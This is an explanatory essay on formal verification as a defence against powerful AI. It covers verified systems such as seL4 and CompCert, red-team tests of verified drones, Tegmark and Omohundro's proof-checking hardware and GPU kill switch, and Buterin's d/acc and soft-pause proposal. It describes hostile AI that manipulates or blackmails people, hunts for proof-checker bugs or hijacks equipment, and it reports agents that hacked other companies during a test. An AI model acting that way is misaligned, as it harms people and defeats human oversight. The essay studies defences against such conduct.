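# Formal verification as a defence against powerful AI: the proposals, the programmes and their critics

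## What a machine-checked proof is, and what had been verified by 2022

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a system meets a stated specification. The proof covers every input, including those an attacker would pick, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

Since 2023 several people have proposed formal verification as a defence against powerful AI, including the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Their proposals differ considerably but share a line of reasoning. Attackers often get into computers through programming errors. A proof can rule out whole classes of such errors, and it holds however capable the attacker is. AI threatens to make attacks much easier, but it may do the same for writing proofs. The strength of this reasoning depends on what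 a proof guarantees and on what people had managed to verify before AI could help.

### Specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a first specification might require only that the output y₁, …, yₙ be in order, meaning y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order. This can be proved correctly in one line, even though the program is useless.

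A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. If "the same items" means only that every value in one list also appears in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The clause must therefore require every value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together, the two clauses allow only one correct output for each list of numbers. They don't limit running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers also satisfies them.

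Serious projects have the same gap. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a verified compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. Correctness here means that the compiler either reports an error or produces faithful code. Leroy points out that a compiler that always reports an error would therefore count as verified. Ordinary testing has to check whether a compiler succeeds on useful programs.

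Suppose the sorting program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number just before the first item that is at least as large. Inserting a number this way into an ordered list keeps the list ordered, and it raises that number's count by one while changing no other count. So if the program handles every list of length n correctly, it also handles every list of length n + 1 correctly. Since an empty list is already sorted, this proves, without running the program, that it handles lists of every length correctly.

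### Why a reader can trust a proof without trusting its author

People write machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (known as Coq until recently). A small program inside it, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. In Coq, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, users mostly build proofs with tactics, which are commands that assemble the logical steps for them. A tactic may work in any way, including by calling outside tools, because the kernel re-checks whatever it produces. Since the kernel's verdict depends only on the proof itself, a reader has the same reason to believe the proof whether a student, a rival company or an AI system wrote it.

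Checking a proof also takes far less computation than finding one. If a proof has fifty steps and ten moves look plausible at each, a blind search may have to try up to 10⁵⁰ sequences, while the checker examines only fifty steps. Insight and heuristics shrink the search enormously, but in any logic rich enough for real software, no algorithm can settle every statement. Leroy's compiler uses the same difference between finding and checking. It has to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at once share a register. Finding a good assignment is a hard combinatorial problem, but checking one only requires looking at each pair of variables in use at once. Leroy therefore left the search to unverified code and verified a simple checker for its answers. If the check fails, compilation stops.

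Proof-carrying code extends this to software delivery. The producer ships a program together with a proof that it satisfies a property such as memory safety (it never reads or writes memory it should not). The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so needs to trust the checker but not the producer.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for its claim to hold. This includes the checker, the specification, and the assumptions about hardware and environment. Checkers have bugs, and Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. They also show how a mistaken assumption can be just as damaging. If someone declares a natural number "less than 0" when they meant "less than 10", they introduce a contradiction, from which the system can prove anything.

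They consider the danger from kernel bugs small for the compiler they studied. Its designers would hardly exploit a bug on purpose, and it seems very unlikely that they would hit one by accident and end up with a subtly wrong compiler that reviewers and tests miss. That argument is sound for honest authors, but a hostile author might search for exactly such a bug, and a defence against powerful AI has to allow for hostile authors. A second, independent checker helps, since a false proof would then have to get past both. Coq comes with a separate checking program that provides some of this independence, and Isabelle can export proofs for a small external checker.

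### Two verified programs

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so any fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel stripped to the minimum. (Kernels in this sense are unrelated to proof kernels.) In 2009, *seL4*, by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, reported a 200,000-line Isabelle proof that the microkernel's 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires.

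The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each system call, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code itself. The team proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the higher level allows. The model lets ordinary programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes, that every system call finishes, and that no malformed argument from a user program can subvert the kernel.

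The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, put the verified portion at 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that the binary code matches the C, which removed the compiler from the list of assumptions but left the others in place. It also describes proofs that seL4 enforces access rights and can keep information from leaking between programs. These properties are closer to what a user cares about than a match between code and specification.

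CompCert, Leroy's compiler, closes a different gap. Verifying a C program achieves little if the compiler then garbles it. The main theorem, which Leroy proved in Coq, is short:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, with B not a runtime error, together imply C ⇓ B.

CompCert's theorem is that if the compiler translates a source program that runs with a given observable behaviour, the compiled code runs with the same behaviour. The guarantee doesn't cover source programs that go wrong, for instance by writing past the end of an array. Leroy listed what a user must still trust: the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language, the parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq development into a runnable program, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the definitions, since no proof can show that a formal definition of C agrees with what programmers take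 C to mean. The errors that outside testers later found in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its hardware model. On Leroy's small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code ran 7% slower than code from GCC, the standard open-source compiler, at GCC's first optimization level and 12% slower at its second.

### An attack on verified aircraft

Neither project shows what happens when skilled people attack a verified system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work. The researchers also worked on cars, but the fullest record covers two aircraft: a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry pilots.

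DARPA engaged a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the vehicles, starting with the original versions. They took over the quadcopter in flight. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The research teams then rebuilt the software over three phases of 18 months each, and the red team returned to test the results.

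In the first phase the team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted programming language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the system discards any unauthenticated or malformed message, and that any valid message received by the aircraft eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but could not break in by radio.

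In the second, harder phase, the mission computer ran seL4, with the security-critical code in one partition and an ordinary, unverified Linux system with a camera application in the other. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They could wreck the camera software, and in one test did so in mid-flight, but in six weeks they failed to get out of the partition or disrupt the flying. In the last phase the helicopter withstood an infected USB device and a camera module carrying malicious code. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reported that the attacks compromised some subsystems without affecting safe operation.

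These results carry weight because the same kind of team, with the same kind of access, had easily hacked the original vehicles. DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, the programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the published accounts come mostly from people who ran or worked on the programme, and a few weeks of failed human attempts do not show that a stronger attacker would also fail.

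The proofs also covered less than the word "verified" suggests. The helicopter's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, and the designers relied on the seL4 computer to shield it from the outside. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified. Much of the code was guaranteed only to be memory-safe, a far weaker property than the one proved for seL4. The rules of the exercise excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware. Jamming the radio remained possible, and Cofer and colleagues concede that they had no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorized user's identity. HACMS also did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure, which *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) examines.

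### What the proofs cost

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its 2009 proof, with 11 going to the proof itself and 9 to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken a little over two person-years. The table compares seL4 and CompCert with three smaller systems from the survey by Fisher and colleagues, and its ratios come from simple division.

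| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 13, without the reusable tools |
| seL4, 2014 | about 10,000 | 480,000, with specifications | 48 | not stated |
| CompCert, first version | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 5 | 3 |
| CertiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, a cryptographic routine | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not stated |
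| RockSalt, a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

Size alone does not explain the ratios, and Fisher and colleagues suggest two other reasons why seL4 took so much effort to verify. First, a compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence, while a microkernel's takes thousands of lines to specify. Second, a compiler is a chain of separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel all depend on one another.

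The effort put into CompCert has grown roughly in line with its size. According to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler*, it grew from 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years to 50,000 lines and four person-years in 2011. It later reached 100,000 lines and six person-years, by the count of AbsInt, the company that sells it. The seL4 proof relies on more than 150 invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every operation, and a new feature can affect any of them. The team needed less than a week to re-verify the kernel after adding one self-contained system call. Another change altered under 5% of the code but affected the whole design, and re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

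Ordinary software is much larger. Before HACMS, the helicopter's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++, not counting the Linux system underneath. At seL4's rate, a full proof of that program would take about 110 person-years, and more if its parts depend heavily on one another. Specialists were also scarce, with a 2006 estimate putting the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

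Later proposals expect AI to take over this proof work, which was by far the largest item in seL4's figures. Writing the abstract specification took only about four person-months. But the people writing the proofs also found where the specification was wrong. While working on the first of the two refinement proofs, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. If a machine writes the proofs, somebody still has to find these errors.

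## Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal that AI systems must carry proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful computers should run only software that comes with a proof of its safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The HACMS programme had shown that proofs can help keep skilled human attackers out of a particular aircraft. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to protect drones, laboratories and chip factories, as well as software, against AI systems far more capable than any human attackers.

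### The premise

AI companies mostly try to make their models behave well by training them on human judgements. Tegmark and Omohundro think this training is valuable but not enough, because other people can undo it. When Meta shared a powerful language model with academic researchers, somebody leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker altered another open model and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Protection therefore has to hold even against AI systems that people have deliberately made hostile.

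Tegmark and Omohundro see mathematical proof as the one tool that can do this. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". The first claim follows from how proof checkers work, and it lets people accept programs and proofs even from a hostile AI. One checker they cite, for the proof language Metamath, is 300 lines of Python. The second claim is much stronger because it concerns what can happen in the physical world.

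### Hardware that refuses unproven code

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis, originally for properties such as type safety (a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs too complex for people, which would let programs carry much stronger guarantees. They also want the processor itself to check each program's proof. If the proof is valid, the program runs and the operating system remembers the result to avoid checking the program again. A program with a faulty or missing proof does not run, whoever owns the machine.

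Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts" to control devices that act on the world. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before each action a device takes, for instance whether an order carries the right cryptographic signature. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a plane that will not fly into buildings. Other contracts would govern how people may change the rules, perhaps by a vote. The hardware would have sensors to detect attempts to pry it open, and would erase its cryptographic keys if they were triggered.

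Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then moves to the GPUs that run AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those. They also describe a kill switch that would let a GPU work only while it received a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens. Whoever issued the tokens could shut down every AI system that depended on them. The token rule is much easier to specify than good behaviour, because it doesn't depend on what the AI is doing.

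### One attack, stage by stage

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and plan how to make it. It hires a chemistry lab to synthesize the DNA and put it into its protein shell, sends AI-controlled drones to release the virus over a city, and then uses AI-run social media accounts to spread the group's message.

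The group would first struggle to get computing power, because chip factories would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks. If it got hold of a data centre anyway, the GPUs there would not run any AI program without a safety certificate. A biochemical design program that did run would produce only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. The DNA synthesizer at the lab and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and the social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

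One working check out of the first five could be enough to stop the attack, so the scheme is more robust than one that relies on a single check. But some checks are much more feasible than others. A GPU can check a program because the program and its specification are both mathematical objects. A proof that a new molecule is safe for humans would need a mathematical model of the human body, and critics later made this their central objection. Proof that an account belongs to a human isn't a mathematical proof, because somebody has to vouch for the person. All the checks also rely on tamper-proof devices, so one flaw in a shared design could defeat several of them at once.

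### Code in place of neural networks

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, but Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models too messy for formal verification. They therefore expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks. They argue that a network's great advantage is in learning, because its output changes smoothly with its parameters and training can improve it a little at a time. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. Under their scheme, AI would learn the algorithm, somebody would extract it as readable code, and AI would prove that the code meets its specification.

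The proposal assumes that readable code exists. Anyone can write out a trained network's billions of multiplications as a program, but the result is no easier to reason about than the network. For some tasks, nobody knows of a more readable program. A commenter on Peter McCluskey's *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper, gave the example of recognizing a dog in a photograph. The best formal definition of "contains a dog" anyone can offer is whatever function a trained network computes.

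Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways of extracting the code. A network could write down what it knows, as human scientists do, but they worry that only an AGI could do this well, by which time it may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the code through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

Tegmark's group has tried this on small networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in December 2023, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated method turned the network into Python code, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen.

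Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, applied the extraction method to 62 tasks that each turn one or two short lists of integers into another. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from step to step. For each task they looked for the smallest network that solved it perfectly, then grouped its internal states into clusters. Binary addition gave four clusters, which they interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. Once every state is represented by bits or integers, the network's behaviour can be written as a finite table, and the method searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

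The method found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. A program counted as correct if it was 100% accurate, so proving it correct would be an additional step. The researchers left out every task that the networks could not learn perfectly, and they called their work a modest first step. One part of the method scales poorly because it tries all (2ᵇ)! ways of matching clusters to strings of b bits, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

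By 2025 Tegmark was more hopeful that networks could export their own knowledge as code. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) pointed out that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence will be very good at exporting their knowledge. He gave no measurements to support this. Even if he is right, extracting knowledge this way would work best for the systems that are most dangerous to build and run without a proof. And if the knowledge that is hard to extract is valuable, developers will have a strong incentive to deploy the network itself.

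### What a proof leaves open

Every proof relies on a trusted base, so the claim that no AI can do what is provably impossible holds only if that base is sound. A clever attacker would look for a false assumption about the machine or its surroundings, or for a harm that the specification allows.

Tegmark and Omohundro give an example of a false assumption. An attacker can hide a tiny capacitor in a chip, so that a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended design would still be correct even though the chip was compromised. As a defence, they propose designs that make flaws easier to detect and manufacturing that is provably protected.

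The paper's cybersecurity example shows that a system can meet its specification and still be insecure. It treats as quite easy the task of specifying that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who talks an employee into handing over a password does not violate that specification. Tegmark and Omohundro do expect AGI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they want contracts in secure hardware, rather than small groups of people, to control dangerous facilities. But people would still issue the credentials and vote on changes to the contracts, and an AI could manipulate them too.

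Tegmark and Omohundro list most of the missing pieces as open research problems. For hardware, they want a theory that bounds the error between a mathematical model and the physical device. For tamper detection, they want proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, and they admit that a device which destroys itself under attack also gives attackers a way to disable it. For sensors, they ask only for greater reliability. McCluskey found this hard to reconcile with the mathematical certainty they claim elsewhere, and he was right. Their statement about provable impossibility applies to programs inside a model, and will apply to drones and laboratories only if somebody solves these problems.

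Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications with AI's help. In his replies to McCluskey's readers, Omohundro suggested starting with digital versions of existing rules, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control for biohazard labs, and with simple requirements for all software, such as never reading memory out of bounds. One commenter objected that nobody can define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" mathematically. Another argued that if an AI translates a plain-English rule into formal mathematics, people have to trust that AI, when proofs were supposed to make such trust unnecessary. These objections are strong against a rule like "don't help terrorists" but weak against one about memory.

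Omohundro has since gone beyond simple cases. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, proposed formalizing money, contracts and voting as well. A reader replied that philosophers do not understand human values well enough for this and are unlikely to do so in time.

### Whether it is the only path

The argument that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property has no proof, Tegmark and Omohundro argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find it.

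This is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, and it doesn't need Gödel. In principle, checking every state the machine can reach would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so in practice people would learn only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. McCluskey adds that the property people ask for will rarely be exactly the one they need. If it is too strict, a safe system may have no proof, and if it is too loose, a dangerous system may have a valid one.

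The proposal also depends on unproved assumptions about cryptography. Provable contracts use digital signatures, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge by trying every possible key. Cryptographers' security proofs assume that the attacker's computing power is limited and that certain mathematical problems are hard. There is good evidence for these assumptions, but Tegmark and Omohundro say that evidence cannot be trusted against an adversary.

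I think a narrower claim still holds, that nothing gives as much assurance against an adversary of unknown ability as a proof from well-founded assumptions. This doesn't mean that every other path ends in disaster. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world in which AGI turns out to be safe from one in which people can be highly confident that it is.

Another objection overstates the limits of verification. According to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that safety is impossible for superintelligent systems. A program could run a second program and then do something unsafe. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program is safe could also tell whether the second program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. Proof-checking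 hardware avoids this problem because it doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. It refuses any program that arrives without a proof, including some that are safe.

### What chip makers and governments would have to do

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a medicine, but they ask for more than drug regulators do. Drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials and weigh it against the benefits, and each country runs its own system. The 2023 proposal would legally require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance, and the standard would have to be global. Attackers could otherwise get around it by buying chips from a country that sold them without restrictions, and they could also use GPUs already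 in circulation. Tegmark and Omohundro say little about how to get governments to agree. They argue that the cost is worth paying, noting that the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year and asking whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

McCluskey noticed that the plan relies on neural networks to discover the algorithms, but its hardware would forbid training them, because training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. Regulators could allow training if somebody proved that no information about the network could leave the training run before the network passed the safety check. Developers would then struggle to find out why a proof had failed, because they couldn't test the network. McCluskey guessed that AI progress would pause for one to ten years if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced GPUs. He gave the strategy about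 a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the whole world required it, but found it hard to see how that would happen.

Tegmark's policy demands have been somewhat looser than the paper's. In the December 2023 talk he said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal. A quantitative bound limits the probability of harm but need not rule it out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had hacked into other companies during a test. Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, and the programme presented him as calling for oversight.

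### From AGI to a messaging app

Since 2023, Tegmark's collaborators have mostly built software for verifying other software. In the 2025 talk, Tegmark called the approach "vericoding": a human writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues found that AI systems could already do this for 27% to 82% of benchmark tasks, depending on the language. Tegmark also said that his team was verifying Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and that it would become the first formally verified messaging app.

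In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark works with, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, made this an open challenge called Signal Shot. *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), by the verification company Cryspen, reported the launch and Cryspen's plan to contribute. Tegmark and the foundation described the stages in a set of slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026). Researchers first verify the abstract protocols against a model of an attacker and, separately, verify individual functions in Signal's code. They then connect the two, and finally deal with how the app manages sessions and combines protocols. In the slides, Tegmark and the foundation asked for help with specifications and proofs, so the work was far from finished, and none of it involved proof-checking chips.

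The slides also divided the labour as the 2023 paper had, with humans writing the specifications and coding agents able to write the proofs. One example is a function that does arithmetic on very large numbers, each stored in five 64-bit pieces. Its specification, which a person can read and judge, requires the result to be correct modulo a fixed number p and each piece to stay within certain bounds.

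Even so, errors get past verification in cryptographic code, where specifications are unusually clear. Signal's newest encryption protocol uses a component from Cryspen's library libcrux, which the company described as formally verified in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic in a public dispute with Cryspen, reported that one function in the component's specification had been wrong since August 2024. The build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, while the project's documentation listed the module as verified. Checking the proof should have exposed the mistake. VeriLib, a catalogue that the Beneficial AI Foundation is building, is meant to prevent this by listing every unproved step and assumption in a project, with the reason for each.

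VeriLib can list only what someone has thought to model. In *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026) found two practical attacks that broke the integrity guarantees of Signal, one of the most heavily analysed messaging apps. Both attacks used poorly documented features that earlier formal analysis had missed. Signal patched both, according to *[Patched] Message injection attacks against Signal*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum. Signal Shot would catch attacks like these only if the people writing its specifications knew about those features.

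## Buterin's defensive acceleration, 2023 to 2025, and the objection from short timelines

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on every government requiring proof-checking hardware, and on somebody setting the rules that the hardware enforces. Vitalik Buterin distrusts such plans. He wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that too many schemes for saving the world give a few people enormous power and rely on them to use it well. His alternative is d/acc (decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration), in which people would build technology that makes them and their computers harder to attack, and adopt it for themselves.

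Tegmark and Omohundro want to limit what an attacker's machines can do, while Buterin wants to harden the targets. A hardened computer protects its owner even if no other country adopts the technology, so d/acc can start without a treaty. But d/acc leaves the attacker's AI free to improve, so its success depends heavily on how much time the defenders have.

### Why free societies need easy defence

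Buterin was responding to accelerationists, including the e/acc ("effective accelerationism") movement, which wants to speed up technology in general, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a techno-optimist manifesto a month earlier. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than people. He took the idea of favouring protective technologies from the effective altruism movement, whose writers call it differential technology development.

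Buterin's political claim is that free societies do best where defence is easy. He partly credits mountains for the survival of Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Mountains also sheltered the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia. He described the open Eurasian steppes as the opposite of a governance utopia.

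The claim rests on how societies deal with attackers. Where attacks are easy, somebody has to identify and punish the attackers, and Buterin thinks communities do this badly without a central authority. He had seen a small example in Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme for Ethereum projects. After a dispute over large payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. Good defences reduce the need for such judgements. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

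A few chosen places cannot establish a general rule, and high ground protects a tyrant's castle as well as a canton. Buterin recognised this in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (January 2025), where he contrasted the Swiss kind of defence with that of medieval lords. So it also matters who controls the defences. Formal verification could serve either kind of defence. A phone proven to run only code approved by its maker keeps thieves out, but it also keeps the owner under the maker's control.

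### What d/acc rules out

The 2025 essay explains the name by dropping one part of it at a time. Without "differential defensive", d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc, which spreads every powerful technology widely. Buterin thinks that this may prevent a global dictatorship, but that where attack is easy there will always be a risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and taking permanent control. Decentralized e/acc also does not deal well with the risk of AI disempowering humans as a whole.

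Defensive acceleration that is not "decentralized and democratic" becomes central control for the sake of safety. The extreme case is a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a tag that streams audio and video to machines for inspection. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the central authorities themselves. He points to Covid, which he says may have come from research funded by several governments, though scientists still dispute that origin.

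Without "acceleration", defensive acceleration becomes an attempt to hold technology back. Buterin thinks delay does great harm, and that in a free world whoever cheats will get ahead, although he concedes that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. His own polls suggest that many people fear delay less than he does. In nine small social media polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. The respondents were mostly people who follow Buterin online, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

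### Where formal verification comes in

Buterin divides defence into four domains. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and biological defence includes clean air and fast vaccines. The other two are digital. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as somebody emptying your wallet, and info defence covers cases where they often can't, such as misinformation.

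Buterin's distinction helps to explain why formal verification belongs to cyber defence. People who agree on what counts as an attack can write a specification that rules it out, such as "no money leaves this wallet without the owner's key", but nobody can write a comparable specification for misleading posts.

Buterin did not mention formal verification in 2023. His examples of progress in cyber defence were secure chips in phones, browsers that keep applications away from a user's files, and operating systems such as GrapheneOS and Qubes. He also wrote at length about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove, for example, that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. Such a proof establishes a fact like citizenship, but it doesn't show that the software that produces it is free of errors.

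Formal verification appears only briefly in the 2025 essay. In a story set in 2042, thousands of people share air-quality readings during an outbreak, with cryptography protecting their privacy. Anyone thinking of contributing can have an AI assistant check formal proofs that the cryptography works, an arrangement that resembles proof-carrying code. Buterin also lists formal verification, sandboxing (confining a program so that it can do little damage) and secure hardware as technologies that are making much better cybersecurity possible.

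These tools complement one another. Verification takes a lot of work, so engineers can verify a small part of a system, confine the rest, and keep the cryptographic keys in protected hardware. The HACMS quadcopter already combined verification and confinement, using the verified seL4 kernel to confine an ordinary Linux system.

Buterin also presents verification as a goal that d/acc shares with the Ethereum community. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and people use it to run programs that hold money. A thief who finds a bug in one of these programs may be able to steal the money permanently. Verified code would protect Ethereum and its users' wallets, and Buterin argues that the same work would make society less vulnerable to cyberattacks, possibly including attacks by a superintelligent AI. The community therefore has its own reasons to fund tools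 that others need. Some of its researchers also worry about AI directly. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation discussed both formal verification and existential risk in *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025).

Cryptocurrency also gives Buterin some evidence that computer security is better than its reputation. Anyone who could hack users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has stayed put for over a decade. That is a serious test against human thieves, but little evidence of how the same wallets would fare against a much more capable AI. Buterin returned to formal verification at length only in May 2026, when, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he proposed systems with highly secure verified cores and sandboxed edges.

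### The objection from short timelines

In the 2023 essay, Buterin did not expect defensive technology to solve the problem of superintelligent AI, and looked instead to brain-computer interfaces and other ways of joining people with machines. People in AI safety replied that the world could build all the defences he wanted if it had half a century to prepare, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They argued that accelerating good technologies was therefore not enough, and that governments also had to slow dangerous ones. Buterin later called this critique the most compelling argument against the essay.

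Buterin did not share the most urgent forecasts. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8% or 9%. He also thought a disaster within five years was less likely than he had thought a year earlier. In January 2025 he nevertheless considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

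Buterin was wary of rules that fit only current technology. California's SB-1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have required safety testing for models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a strong model for a reported $6 million. He also expected any government to exempt its own military, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe. So he looked for measures that did not depend on how developers train AI and that left less room for exemptions.

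The milder measure was liability, which lets victims sue for damage. Buterin preferred to hold the users of AI liable first, because they decide what it does, and to include the companies that offer or develop it, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do something catastrophic, an idea he considered under-explored. A hospital or data centre would then have a financial reason to secure its machines before an attack and to ask suppliers for better software, including verified software.

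Liability gives a firm only a limited incentive to protect itself, though. Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs servers that an AI could use to cause $10 billion in damage. Software that cut the chance of this by one percentage point would prevent $100 million in expected damage. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so the software is worth only $500,000 to it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, since insurers would want to know how well their clients had protected themselves. Liability cannot work at all if nobody is left to sue, and Buterin conceded that it does not reach militaries and others above the law.

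If stronger measures proved necessary, Buterin favoured a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Governments could register AI hardware and verify its location. Alternatively, manufacturers could put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval each week.

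This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's kill switch, but in Buterin's version each signature would apply to every device at once, so the signatories could not keep their allies' machines running while stopping everyone else's. Because all three must sign, any one of them could start a pause by refusing, and an AI that wanted to prevent a pause would have to control all three bodies or steal their keys. But one careless or hostile body could also shut down the world's data centres for no good reason.

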